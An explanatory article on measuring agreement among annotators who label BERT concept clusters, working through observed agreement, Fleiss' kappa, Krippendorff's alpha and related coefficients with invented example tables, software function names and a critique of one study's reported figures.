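# Measuring agreement between annotators who label neural-network concepts: observed agreement, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

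## What are annotators asked when they judge a cluster of tokens?

Inter-annotator agreement is how often people give the same answers when they label the same material separately. Researchers measure it to check that the labels do not depend on who assigned them. In interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks work internally, annotators look at groups of a language model's internal representations and say whether each group stands for a concept and, if so, which one.

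Three statistics are commonly used to measure agreement between annotators. Average observed agreement is the share of annotator pairs that gave the same answer, averaged over the items. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha also compare annotators' answers, but correct for the agreement expected if the answers were unrelated to the items. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (Dalvi, Khan and colleagues, 2022) reports all three for BERT, a language model from Google. The meaning of these figures depends on what the annotators saw and which questions they answered.

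### From sentences to clusters

BERT takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a series of layers, twelve in the version that Dalvi and colleagues used. Each layer recalculates every vector using the tokens around it, and the result is the token's representation at that layer. Each occurrence of a word therefore has its own representation. For example, the number 9.6 has different vectors in a sentence about percentages and a sentence about billions of euros.

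Dalvi and colleagues began with 250,000 sentences of news text from 2018, about five million tokens. This was too much for their clustering method, because its memory use grows with the square of the number of vectors, and 200,000 vectors take about 400 gigabytes. So they dropped words that occur only once, words that occur more than ten times, and closed-class words such as "the" and "of". This left about 210,000 tokens, roughly 4% of the total (calculated from their counts). Where BERT splits a word into pieces, they averaged the vectors of the pieces. The annotators therefore looked for concepts only among fairly uncommon content words.

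Clustering then brings together tokens whose vectors lie close to each other. The method starts with every token as a cluster of its own and merges two clusters at a time. At each step it picks the pair whose merger adds least to the total spread inside clusters, a rule that goes by the name of Ward's criterion. For clusters A and B, with |A| and |B| tokens and mean vectors m_A and m_B, the added spread is

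|A| · |B| / (|A| + |B|) × ‖m_A − m_B‖²

In an invented example, merging two single tokens at a squared distance of 4 raises the total squared distance from tokens to their cluster means by 2, while merging two clusters of ten tokens whose means are equally far apart raises it by 20. Merging stops at a number of clusters that the researcher sets in advance. Dalvi and colleagues chose 1,000 per layer by trial, because two standard techniques for choosing the number had given no reliable answer. They wanted to avoid having many clusters with more than 1,000 tokens or many with fewer than five distinct words. Their choice works out to an average of about 210 tokens per cluster. The step-by-step merging also produces a tree, in which two clusters that would merge with each other next are siblings.

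None of this establishes that a cluster means anything, because the algorithm returns 1,000 clusters even from pure noise. Dalvi and colleagues tried an automatic check, which matched a cluster to an existing linguistic category if at least 90% of its tokens carried that category's tag. Parts of speech matched 297 of the 1,000 final-layer clusters and letter case matched 229, while each of the other eight tag sets matched fewer than 10%. With only nine coarse parts of speech, the part-of-speech matches rose to half of the clusters.

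A cluster can also match a part-of-speech tag that misses what distinguishes it. For example, two sibling clusters consist entirely of decimal numbers and both get the tag "cardinal number", but one holds percentages and the other sums of money. The part-of-speech tags have no category for this difference, though a person who reads the sentences sees it at once.

### Two questions and a name

Dalvi and colleagues defined a concept loosely for the annotators, as "a group of words that are meaningful". The words may be related by meaning (names of ice-hockey teams), grammar (first-person singular verbs), position in the sentence, or spelling (words that begin with "anti"). If no human can identify a relation, the cluster counts as uninterpretable. The team adds that BERT may well have learned relations that people cannot grasp, so an "uninterpretable" label partly reflects the annotators' own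 limits.

Because annotation is expensive, the team limited it to 279 of the final layer's 1,000 clusters, chosen at random, and used three annotators. The screen showed each cluster as a word cloud, with frequent words in larger type, together with the sentences in which the words occurred. *ConceptX* (Alam, Dalvi and colleagues, 2022) describes the annotation platform, which also let annotators look up unfamiliar words on Google. It mentions six linguists, while the BERT study reports three annotators. Both numbers could be right if six people shared the work and three of them judged each cluster, but that is a guess.

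The annotators answered up to two questions per cluster:

- Q1 asked whether the cluster is meaningful.
- Q2 asked whether the cluster and a second one would still make sense as a single, larger group.

In Q2, annotators saw the cluster next to its sibling. For instance, a cluster of American rock bands and a cluster of British ones combine into a cluster of rock bands. The platform showed Q2 only where the algorithm had identified a sibling. It had not identified one for every cluster, presumably because some clusters would next merge with a larger group rather than a single neighbour.

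Both questions allowed three answers: yes, no, and "don't know or can't judge". The written instructions do not clearly separate the last two. "No" was for a group that does not represent anything meaningful. "Don't know" was for cases with too little information, but the instructions also recommended it when the word group "is not understandable at all". Two annotators who are equally baffled by the same cluster could therefore choose different answers, and an agreement statistic would count this as disagreement even though their impressions were identical.

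An annotator who answered yes then named the concept. Names run from general to specific, as in SEM:origin:europe:germany, where SEM stands for semantics. The list of names was empty at the start. The team added labels to it as it finalised them, and annotators in the next round could pick a name from the list or create a new one. The list saved time and kept spellings uniform, but it may also account for some of the agreement on names in later rounds.

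A consolidation step then resolved the remaining disagreements and left one final answer per cluster. The study's agreement figures (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61 for Q1 and 0.64 for Q2) compare each annotator with this consolidated answer, not with the other annotators, which raises a separate statistical problem.

In the final answers to Q1, 243 of the 279 clusters (87.1%) were judged meaningful and 36 were not. For Q2, 142 of the 187 sibling pairs (75.9%) were judged able to combine into a meaningful group. Dalvi and colleagues don't report how many answers were "don't know". Since 243 and 36 add up to 279, any such answers to Q1 either disappeared during consolidation or were counted as not meaningful. If they were counted as not meaningful, the 36 may include clusters that annotators couldn't judge.

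Later projects have kept the general design but use language models for much of the naming. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) applies the design to models of program code. People labelled 500 clusters from token lists and code contexts, GPT-4o also labelled clusters, and a user study compared the two sets of labels. The Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI), which produced the BERT study, has since released 39,000 concepts from five models, which it annotated with ChatGPT.

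### Three kinds of judgement

The procedure produces answers of different shapes, and a statistic that suits one of them can mislead on another.

The simplest question has a yes-or-no answer. Two annotators either agree or disagree, and the only complication is how often they would agree by chance, which depends on how unevenly the answers are split. When nearly nine clusters in ten are meaningful, two people who said yes almost every time without looking would agree on most of them.

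An answer with an opt-out forces a decision on whoever does the analysis. "Don't know" can be a third category like the others, or a missing answer, or a weak form of "no". Take three annotators and count the pairs that agree (the examples are invented and the arithmetic follows from them):

| Answers for one cluster | Opt-out as a third category | Opt-out as missing | Opt-out as "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
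| yes, yes, don't know | 1 of 3 pairs | 1 of 1 pair | 1 of 3 pairs |
| no, no, don't know | 1 of 3 pairs | 1 of 1 pair | 3 of 3 pairs |

The same answers give agreement of a third or of 100%, depending on how the analysts treat opt-outs. The right treatment depends on what annotators meant by opting out, which is hard to tell when the instructions allow it both for missing information and for incomprehensible clusters. Readers need to know at least how many opt-outs there were and which rule the analysts applied.

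Concept labels are harder still, because a cluster may have several. One cluster of German surnames in the BERT study has four: last name, German origin, proper noun and title case. Suppose one annotator writes all four and another leaves out title case. Under a strict rule, they disagree as much as if the second annotator had written an unrelated label such as "weather". Most people would want to give partial credit, which requires deciding how much to give and whether "Europe" is close enough to "Germany" to earn any.

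The instructions made such partial overlaps likely. Annotators had to put semantics first, syntax second and other aspects after that, but according to the study's main text, a cluster with several properties gets a label for each. One annotator could therefore give only the semantic label while another also labeled the capital letters, and each would be following one of these rules.

The reported number of labels varies. Dalvi and colleagues give 174 in their main text and 183 in the appendix. The project's dataset page, QCRI's *BERT Concept Net*, now lists 219 and describes the dataset as still growing. The page also has the raw annotations to download.

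### Agreement, reliability and validity

Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, distinguish agreement, reliability and validity. Agreement is a fact about the answers, and reliability is an inference from it. If people who label the same items keep producing similar results, they have probably understood the instructions in the same way and will go on applying them consistently. Validity means that the labels are true of what is being studied. Showing validity requires reliability, because when annotators contradict each other, either some of them are wrong or the scheme is unsuitable. But reliability does not guarantee validity, since annotators who share a prejudice can agree and all be wrong.

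Whether the tokens in a cluster share a property is a separate question from whether the model uses that property to predict words. The first can be checked directly, as when an atlas confirms that a list of places lies in Germany. Annotators see a word cloud and some sentences but never see the model predicting words, so they can't directly observe whether it uses the property.

BERT's representations contain information about phrase boundaries, but removing it did not make BERT worse at predicting words. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained one linear classifier on the last layer's representations to tell whether a word begins a phrase, and another to tell whether it ends one. The classifiers were right 85.1% and 83.1% of the time, while always guessing the more common answer would score about 59%. To delete the information, the team trained a classifier,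 removed the directions it relied on from the vectors, and repeated this with new classifiers until they did no better than guessing. BERT's word-prediction accuracy was 94.0% before the deletion, 94.2% without information about phrase starts, and 94.3% without information about phrase ends.

If every word in a cluster opens a phrase, three annotators who know some grammar could all answer yes to Q1 and write the same syntactic label. Agreement would be perfect, and the label would describe the words correctly. But on this evidence, BERT's last layer can predict those words without the syntactic property that the label names.

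The evidence has limits. Those accuracies are for sentences in which BERT can see the word it has to predict, which is also how Dalvi and colleagues obtained their vectors. When the word is masked and BERT must predict it from context, the deletion does lower accuracy, from 57.7% to 56.9% for phrase starts and 56.2% for phrase ends. These drops are slightly larger than those from deleting the same number of random directions. The technique also removes only what a linear classifier can find.

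Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, raise a different objection, that the deletion method also damages other information. In their rerun, deleting random directions hurt word prediction more than the targeted deletion did for two of three properties. More precise methods still showed that BERT relies on parts of speech and on dependency relations (which word depends on which). They had no data for phrase boundaries, so they did not rerun that test. But removing too much should make a property look more important than it is, so this flaw can hardly explain why phrase boundaries appeared unimportant.

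Researchers can apply the same test to clusters. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) uses Ward clustering with 400 clusters as a baseline. It tests, without annotators, whether the model uses a concept by removing the direction of the cluster's centre from the representations.

Annotators can also agree on a description that holds only for the text in front of them. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed pairs of annotators the ten sentences that most strongly activated a given neuron, a unit of BERT's final layer, and asked whether the sentences shared a pattern. The two annotators disagreed on only 2 of 25 neurons, compared with 11 of 29 sets of random sentences. Yet the patterns changed with the source of the sentences. Neuron 221 seemed to respond to the meaning of songs when the sentences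 were questions from the website Quora, but to historical events, or perhaps just to sentences that open with a date, when they came from Wikipedia. Dalvi and colleagues took every cluster they showed their annotators from a single collection of news.

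## How are the three statistics calculated?

All three statistics are calculated from a list of which annotator gave which answer for which cluster. Table A is a small example in which three annotators judged whether each of ten clusters is meaningful, answering yes or no for every cluster. The answers are invented, so the figures calculated from Table A are not published results.

Table A. Ten clusters and three annotators

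| Cluster | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Yes | No | Agreeing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 (each) | yes | yes | yes | 3 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| 8 | yes | yes | no | 2 | 1 | 1 of 3 |
| 9 | yes | no | no | 1 | 2 | 1 of 3 |
| 10 | no | no | no | 0 | 3 | 3 of 3 |
| All ten | 9 yes | 8 yes | 7 yes | 24 | 6 | 26 of 30 |

### Average observed agreement

For two annotators, observed agreement is just the share of clusters on which they agree. For larger groups, the statistician Joseph Fleiss proposed in 1971 to count the pairs that agree. If n annotators judge a cluster, and n_yes and n_no of them answer yes and no, the agreement on that cluster is

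P_i = [n_yes(n_yes − 1) + n_no(n_no − 1)] / [n(n − 1)]

For cluster 8 this is (2 × 1 + 1 × 0) / (3 × 2) = 1/3, because annotators 1 and 2 agree and the other two pairs don't. Eight clusters score 1 and two score 1/3, so the mean over clusters is

P_o = (8 × 1 + 2 × 1/3) / 10 = 0.867

Averaging over pairs of annotators instead of over clusters gives the same observed agreement. Annotators 1 and 2 agree on nine of the ten clusters, 2 and 3 on nine, and 1 and 3 on eight. The mean of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 is again 0.867.

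Observed agreement (P_o) differs from the share of clusters on which all annotators agree, which is 0.8 in Table A. The two figures diverge as the number of annotators grows. If one of ten annotators dissents on every cluster, no cluster is unanimous, but 36 of the 45 pairs of annotators agree on each cluster, so P_o is 0.8. A paper that reports "80% agreement" among more than two people should therefore specify which figure it is using.

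P_o also has a minimum above zero when there are more than two annotators. If three people can only answer yes or no, at least two must give the same answer, so at least one of the three pairs always agrees. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) gives the minimum for any number of annotators. It is zero for two annotators, 1/3 for three or four, and 0.4 for five. It approaches 1/2 as the number grows, so an observed agreement of 50% in a large group is close to the lowest possible.

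### Fleiss' kappa

Correcting P_o for chance requires a model of answering by chance. In Fleiss' model, all the answers go into one bag, which for Table A holds 24 slips marked yes and 6 marked no. For each cluster, every annotator draws a slip, reads it out and puts it back. Two annotators both draw yes with probability 0.8 × 0.8 and both draw no with probability 0.2 × 0.2, so

P_e = 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

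With more than two categories, P_e is the sum of the squared shares of all of them. Kappa then divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that was achievable beyond chance:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e) = (0.867 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.583

The same calculation works with counts of pairs. By chance, 20.4 of the 30 pairs would agree, which leaves 9.6 that could agree beyond chance. In fact 26 pairs agreed, 5.6 more than chance, and 5.6 / 9.6 = 0.583. A kappa of 0.583 therefore means that the annotators achieved 58% of the possible agreement beyond chance, not that they agreed on 58% of the clusters.

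As Menzner and Leidner stress, the chance term follows from a model of how people would have answered, so the 0.68 is not an observed value. It would be the same if all three annotators had studied every cluster carefully and 80% of the clusters really were meaningful. The chance term rises as one answer comes to dominate, which is why kappa can be low when raw agreement is high.

Fleiss' kappa uses only the counts in the "Yes" and "No" columns, so swapping the answers of annotators 1 and 3 on cluster 8 would not change its value. Different people can therefore judge different clusters, as long as each cluster gets the same number of answers.

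### Krippendorff's alpha

Alpha, which the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff developed for the analysis of texts, counts disagreements instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Here D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. For unordered categories such as yes and no, the distance between two answers is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. Alpha can also be calculated with other distances, for instance between sets of labels that partly overlap, and when some answers are missing.

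*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021) converts a table of raw answers into a coincidence matrix, which counts how often each pair of answers occurs on the same cluster. The matrix counts every pair in both directions (annotator 1 with 2, and 2 with 1), so three annotators produce six ordered pairs per cluster. Each ordered pair has a weight of 1/(n − 1), which is one half for n = 3 annotators, so the matrix entries add up to the number of answers, M = 30.

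Clusters 1 to 7 add 7 × 6 × ½ = 21 to the yes-yes cell. Cluster 8 adds 1 to yes-yes and 1 to each of the two mixed cells. Cluster 9 adds 1 to no-no and 1 to each mixed cell, and cluster 10 adds 3 to no-no.

| | yes | no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 22 | 2 | 24 |
| no | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 24 | 6 | 30 |

The mixed cells hold the disagreements:

D_o = (2 + 2) / 30 = 0.133

This equals 1 − P_o. For the expected disagreement, take all 30 answers regardless of cluster and form every ordered pair of two different slips. There are 30 × 29 = 870 such pairs, and in 2 × 24 × 6 = 288 of them one slip says yes and the other no:

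D_e = 288 / 870 = 0.331

α = 1 − 0.133 / 0.331 = 0.597

Artstein and Poesio derive the same formula from the analysis of variance, which makes alpha look less arbitrary. If yes is coded as 1 and no as 0, and annotators agree, the numbers vary between clusters but hardly at all within one. Alpha is 1 minus the variance within clusters divided by the total variance. In Table A, the squared deviations within clusters add up to 1.333, with 10 × 2 = 20 degrees of freedom, so the variance within clusters is 0.0667. The squared deviations from the overall mean of 0.8 add up to 4.8, with 29 degrees of freedom, so the total variance is 0.1655. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.0667 / 0.1655 = 0.597, as before.

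### Why kappa and alpha nearly coincide

The two coefficients differ by 0.014 on Table A entirely because Fleiss' model puts the first annotator's slip back in the bag before the second annotator draws. The second annotator then has a 1 in M chance of drawing the same slip, which always matches itself. This makes the expected agreement slightly too high and Fleiss' kappa slightly too low. Alpha's model keeps the first slip out of the bag, which Menzner and Leidner describe as drawing two distinct values without replacement. Observed agreement also excludes comparisons of an answer with itself, so alpha calculates observed and expected agreement consistently.

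The size of the effect follows in a few steps. Two draws with replacement give different answers only if they pick different slips, which has probability 1 − 1/M, and those two slips also differ, which has probability D_e:

1 − P_e = (1 − 1/M) × D_e

Kappa's distance from 1 is D_o / (1 − P_e), and alpha's is D_o / D_e. Therefore

1 − α = (1 − κ) × (1 − 1/M)

α = κ + (1 − κ) / M

This formula holds exactly for any number of unordered categories, as long as every cluster has the same number of answers. For Table A it gives 0.583 + 0.417 / 30 = 0.597, as calculated above. The gap between alpha and kappa can't exceed 1/M unless kappa is negative.

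*DKPro Agreement* (Meyer et al., 2014) includes an example with four categories that can be used as a check. Three annotators judged nine items, so M is 27, and the software returned an alpha of 0.642. The article doesn't give Fleiss' kappa, but it prints the annotators' answers, and calculating kappa from them gives 0.628. Adding (1 − 0.628) / 27 gives 0.642, which matches the software's alpha.

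In a study of realistic size, kappa and alpha are almost equal. In the BERT study, Dalvi and colleagues paired each annotator with the consolidated answers, so for Q1 M is 2 × 279 = 558. If kappa were 0.583, as in Table A, alpha would be 0.584. For the study's own Q1 figures, the formula predicts a gap of 0.0007, which may not be visible after rounding to three decimals. This fits the reported values, which are 0.604 on both coefficients for two annotators, and a kappa of 0.622 and an alpha of 0.623 for the third.

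The Q2 figures don't fit the formula. With complete data, alpha can't be lower than Fleiss' kappa, but the study reports a lower alpha for all three annotators. For one of them, alpha is 0.592 and kappa is 0.602. Either some answers were missing or the two columns were calculated using different definitions or different data.

On complete yes-or-no data, alpha and Fleiss' kappa therefore give the same information about the annotators. If a paper reports both and they match, the match only confirms the arithmetic.

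### One, zero and negative values

A value of 1 means that all annotators agreed on every cluster. However, if all annotators answer yes for every cluster, observed agreement and P_e are both 1, so kappa becomes 0/0. In the Python library NLTK, the alpha function returns 1 in this case, while the function for Fleiss' kappa divides by zero and stops with an error.

Zero means that agreement is exactly what the chance model predicts, which can still be high. On Table A, kappa would be zero if about 68% of the pairs agreed. The two coefficients have slightly different zero points. If someone repeatedly shuffled the 30 answers and dealt them out at random, three to each cluster, alpha would average exactly 0 and Fleiss' kappa would average −1/29, or about −0.034.

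A negative value means that annotators agreed less often than expected by chance. This can happen if two of them understand the instructions in opposite ways, for instance if one answers yes when the words share a meaning and the other answers yes when they don't. Random variation in a small sample can also produce a negative value.

How far below zero a coefficient can fall depends on the data. Two annotators who each say yes to half of the clusters and disagree on every one get a kappa of −1. Three annotators can't reach −1, because at least one pair agrees on each cluster. Menzner and Leidner find the lowest possible agreement by keeping the number of yes answers fixed and spreading them as evenly as possible over the clusters. For Table A, this means six clusters with two yes answers and four with three. Then 18 of the 30 pairs agree, and kappa is (0.6 − 0.68) / 0.32 = −0.25, so a kappa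 of −0.2 would be close to the worst possible result here.

### Scott's pi, Cohen's kappa and the version by Davies and Fleiss

Several related coefficients use the formula (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e) with the same P_o. They differ in whose answer shares they use to calculate P_e, which is hard to tell from their names.

Scott's pi (1955) is for two annotators and pools their answers to calculate P_e. Annotators 1 and 2 in Table A agree on nine of the ten clusters. Together they said yes 17 times out of 20, a share of 0.85, so P_e is 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745 and pi is 0.608.

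Cohen's kappa, from 1960, is also for two annotators, but it calculates chance agreement, P_e, from each annotator's own label frequencies. Annotator 1 said yes to 90% of the clusters and annotator 2 to 80%, so P_e is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and kappa is 0.615.

Cohen's kappa is never lower than Scott's pi, because pi pools the two annotators' shares, which can only raise the expected agreement. For each category, the increase is a quarter of the squared difference between their shares. With two categories, the total increase is half the squared difference in their yes shares, here 0.1² / 2 = 0.005. If both annotators say yes equally often, the two coefficients are identical.

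Artstein and Poesio argue that pooled shares give the chance agreement between arbitrary annotators, while individual shares give the chance agreement between the particular people who did the work. The choice should depend on which of these a researcher wants to know. They reject the conclusions of some writers that Cohen's kappa rewards people for using the categories differently, and of others that pooled coefficients are valid only if people use the categories in the same way. For concept labels, the usual claim is that anybody with the same instructions would answer in much the same way, which favours pooling.

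Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi to more than two annotators, although Fleiss named it after Cohen's coefficient. Artstein and Poesio trace much of the later confusion to that name. *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient* (2022) reports that Cohen's kappa itself was extended later, by Conger in 1980 and by Davies and Fleiss in 1982. The Davies and Fleiss version calculates Cohen's P_e for every pair of annotators, averages them, and puts the average into the formula once. For Table A, the three P_e values are 0.74, 0.66 and 0.62. Their mean is 0.673, and the coefficient is 0.592.

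A cruder method is to calculate Cohen's kappa for each pair of annotators and average the results. On Table A, this gives 0.615, 0.412 and 0.737, with a mean of 0.588. This is close to the Davies and Fleiss value but differs from it because their method averages observed and expected agreement across pairs before calculating kappa.

### Alpha is not Cohen's kappa for two annotators

With two annotators, unordered categories and no missing answers, alpha equals Scott's pi (π) plus (1 − π) / M, where M is the total number of answers, because alpha pools both annotators' answers. Alpha is often wrongly equated with Cohen's kappa in this case. For example, *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing agreement statistics, calls the two "mathematically equivalent".

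The difference can be large. Suppose two annotators judge 100 clusters. Annotator A says yes to 90 of them and annotator B says yes to 50. Both say yes to 50, both say no to 10, and only A says yes to the other 40, so observed agreement is 0.6.

| | Expected agreement | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.50 | 0.200 |
| Scott's pi | 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 | 0.048 |
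| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − (2 × 140 × 60) / (200 × 199) = 0.578 | 0.052 |

Alpha and Cohen's kappa would still differ with more data. With 10,000 clusters and the same proportions, Cohen's kappa would still be 0.200, while alpha would be even closer to Scott's pi. Alpha and Cohen's kappa only approach each other if the two annotators use the categories equally often and M is large. This is common enough in practice to explain why people still make the claim. When agreement is high, the annotators must use the categories about equally often, so all these coefficients are close. In an example by Artstein and Poesio with 88% observed agreement on three categories, Scott's pi is 0.7995 and Cohen's kappa is 0.8013.

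In the example with 100 clusters, annotator B has a much stricter idea than A of what counts as meaningful. Cohen's kappa includes part of this difference in its chance term, while alpha counts all of it as disagreement. Alpha, the lower figure, is therefore the better measure of whether the written instructions alone lead people to the same answers.

### Which software function calculates which coefficient

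Function names in statistical software cause the same confusion. The table below covers two Python libraries, NLTK and statsmodels, and the R package irr. The last column gives the value for Table A.

| Coefficient | NLTK | statsmodels | irr | Table A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average observed agreement | `avg_Ao()` | no separate function | `agree()`, for two annotators | 0.867 |
| Fleiss' kappa | `pi()` | `fleiss_kappa()` | `kappam.fleiss()` | 0.583 |
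| Mean of Cohen's kappas over pairs | `kappa()` | `cohens_kappa()`, one pair at a time | `kappam.light()` | 0.588 |
| Davies and Fleiss | `multi_kappa()` | none | `kappam.fleiss()` with `exact = TRUE` | 0.592 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | `alpha()` | none | `kripp.alpha()` | 0.597 |

The most likely mistake is calling NLTK's `kappa()` to get Fleiss' kappa, because no NLTK function has Fleiss in its name. `kappa()` returns the mean of Cohen's kappas over pairs of annotators. In the code comments of *Source code for nltk.metrics.agreement*, Lippincott describes `kappa()` as averaging "naively" over pairs and `pi()` as the many-annotator version of Scott's coefficient. But NLTK's documentation page describes `pi()` only in terms of Scott's coefficient and a "K" from a 1988 textbook, so a reader has to know already that this K is Fleiss' kappa. Running the module from the command line without naming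 a coefficient also uses `kappa()`.

In statsmodels, `fleiss_kappa()` calculates Fleiss' kappa. Its input is a table of counts with one row per cluster and one column per category, like the "Yes" and "No" columns of Table A. A helper function, `aggregate_raters()`, produces these counts from raw answers. *Source code for statsmodels.stats.inter_rater* (Perktold, 2012) shows that the function calculates the average observed agreement but returns only kappa, so anyone who wants to report both has to calculate P_o separately. The function stops with an error if clusters have different numbers of answers.

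The same function computes a different coefficient when called with `method="randolph"`, which sets chance agreement to one over the number of categories, regardless of the answers people gave. For Table A, P_e falls from 0.68 to 0.5 and the result rises from 0.583 to 0.733. Perktold's notes cite a proof that this variant is never lower than Fleiss' kappa. If a paper says only "we used statsmodels", readers can't tell which of the two coefficients it reports.

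A program that uses the correct formula can still give a wrong result on a large data set. Meyer and colleagues took a table of 100 items from Artstein and Poesio, for which Cohen's kappa is 0.35, and multiplied all its counts by 500. This should not change kappa, but they warn that a careless implementation can return 0.82, because the products of large counts overflow the space the program reserves for a number. Running a small example such as Table A through a program shows which coefficient it calculates, but checking for overflow requires the same example with much larger counts.

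## Why can raw agreement be high while kappa is low?

Kappa can be low despite high raw agreement because it corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which rises when one answer dominates. Kappa can even be negative when 87% of the pairs agree.

### Three tables with the same raw agreement

Like Table A, Tables B and C are invented and have three annotators and ten clusters. In Table B, the annotators all say yes to four clusters and all say no to four. They split two to one on the remaining two, for yes on one and for no on the other. In Table C, they all say yes to eight clusters and split two to one for yes on the remaining two. In all three tables, the annotators are unanimous on eight clusters, and 26 of the 30 pairs agree.

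| | Table B | Table A | Table C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes answers out of 30 | 15 | 24 | 28 |
| Observed agreement (P_o) | 0.867 | 0.867 | 0.867 |
| Chance agreement (P_e) | 0.500 | 0.680 | 0.876 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.733 | 0.583 | −0.071 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.742 | 0.597 | −0.036 |

The tables differ only in prevalence, the share of all answers that fall in a given category (here "yes"). Each table contains four disagreeing pairs. If the annotators had drawn their answers from the bag in Fleiss' model, about 15 pairs would disagree in Table B, 9.6 in Table A and 3.73 in Table C. Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of actual to expected disagreements, so four disagreements give 1 − 4/15 = 0.73 in Table B and 1 − 4/3.73 = −0.07 in Table C.

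The negative value for Table C makes some sense, because all of the raw agreement is agreement on "yes". The table contains only two "no" answers, on different clusters. Someone using the table to find meaningless clusters would have only those two candidates, and two of the three annotators judged each one meaningful.

When one answer dominates, a single annotator's change of mind can move kappa from very low to moderate. If both "no" answers had fallen on the same cluster, 28 pairs would agree, P_o would be 0.933, and kappa would rise from −0.07 to 0.46. In Table B, the same rise in P_o would lift kappa only from 0.73 to about 0.87.

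### The two questions in the BERT study

Prevalence also explains an odd result in the BERT study. Dalvi and colleagues give all three statistics for each annotator, compared with the consolidated answer:

| | Fleiss' kappa | Krippendorff's alpha | Observed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Q1: is the cluster meaningful?** | | | |
| Annotator 1 | 0.604 | 0.604 | 0.915 |
| Annotator 2 | 0.622 | 0.623 | 0.921 |
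| Annotator 3 | 0.604 | 0.604 | 0.915 |
| Average | 0.610 | 0.610 | 0.917 |
| **Q2: do the two clusters combine?** | | | |
| Annotator 1 | 0.702 | 0.700 | 0.853 |
| Annotator 2 | 0.625 | 0.621 | 0.814 |
| Annotator 3 | 0.602 | 0.592 | 0.797 |
| Average | 0.643 | 0.638 | 0.821 |

Annotators matched the consolidated answer more often on Q1 than on Q2, yet kappa is lower for Q1. The study doesn't print the chance terms, but rearranging the formula for kappa recovers them:

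P_e = (P_o − κ) / (1 − κ)

This gives a chance agreement of about 0.79 for Q1 and 0.50 for Q2. Per 100 clusters, chance would produce about 21 disagreements on Q1, and 8 occurred. On Q2, chance would produce about 50, and 18 occurred. Annotators disagreed more than twice as often on Q2, but their disagreements were a slightly smaller fraction of the number expected by chance.

The Q1 chance term fits a yes-or-no question, since it corresponds to 88% yes answers, close to the 87.1% in the final answers. The Q2 term is too low for a yes-or-no question. With 75.9% yes, as in the final answers, P_e would be about 0.63. It can't fall below 0.5 with only two possible answers, yet the figures for annotator 3 imply 0.49. The team probably counted "don't know or can't judge" as a third answer. If they had counted only yes and no, and P_o had stayed the same, kappa for Q2 would be roughly 0.51, lower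 than for Q1. The ranking of the two questions by kappa may therefore depend on how the team counted opt-outs.

The table also gives annotator 1's agreement with the consolidated answer on Q1 as 0.915, which no whole number of matches out of 279 clusters can produce, since 255 matches would give 0.914 and 256 would give 0.918. The same problem affects annotator 3 on Q1, and annotators 1 and 2 on Q2 if all 187 sibling pairs counted. Presumably some answers were missing, which would also help to explain why alpha and kappa are inconsistent on Q2.

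### Agreement on "yes" and agreement on "no"

Specific agreement is agreement calculated for one answer only. For "no", it is the probability that a second annotator says no to a cluster when a first annotator has said no. With n annotators per cluster, of whom n_no say no, it is

S_no = Σ n_no(n_no − 1) / Σ n_no(n − 1)

where the sums run over all clusters. In Table A, S_no is 8/12 = 0.667, and the same calculation for yes gives S_yes = 44/48 = 0.917. In Table B, both are 0.867. In Table C, S_yes is 0.929 and S_no is zero.

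For yes-or-no answers, these two figures contain kappa. Write D for the share of pairs that disagree (1 − P_o), and p for the share of yes answers. In half of the disagreements the first annotator says no and in half yes, so

S_no = 1 − D / [2(1 − p)]

S_yes = 1 − D / (2p)

S_yes + S_no − 1 = 1 − D / [2p(1 − p)] = κ

For Table A, kappa is 0.917 + 0.667 − 1 = 0.583. A second annotator says no with probability 0.667 when the first says no, and with probability 1 − 0.917 = 0.083 when the first says yes. Kappa is the difference between these two probabilities, so it measures how much one annotator's answer changes the probability that another gives the same answer. When annotators guess, the two probabilities are equal and kappa is zero.

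The average Q1 figures of the BERT study, treated as yes-or-no answers, give a specific agreement of about 0.95 on yes and 0.66 on no. A typical annotator had rejected about 22 of the 36 clusters that the team finally rejected, and about 9 that the team finally accepted (these counts are approximate because they are calculated from the published averages). The two kinds of mismatch partly cancel out, so they barely affect the estimate that 87% of clusters are meaningful. But the annotators agreed much less on which clusters to reject, which matters to anyone studying what makes a cluster uninterpretable.

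### Is a low kappa a paradox?

In 1990, Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described two paradoxes of Cohen's kappa, one of which is the prevalence effect. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives the usual medical example: if a disease is rare, radiologists can agree on nearly every patient and still get a low kappa, which the review describes as "highly contradictory".

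The other paradox is that Cohen's kappa can rise when annotators differ more in how often they say yes. The two annotators in the earlier example said yes to 90 and 50 of 100 clusters, agreed on 60, and had a Cohen's kappa of 0.200. If both had said yes to 70 clusters and still agreed on 60, Cohen's kappa would be only 0.048. Fleiss' kappa and alpha pool the annotators' answers, so only the prevalence effect affects them.

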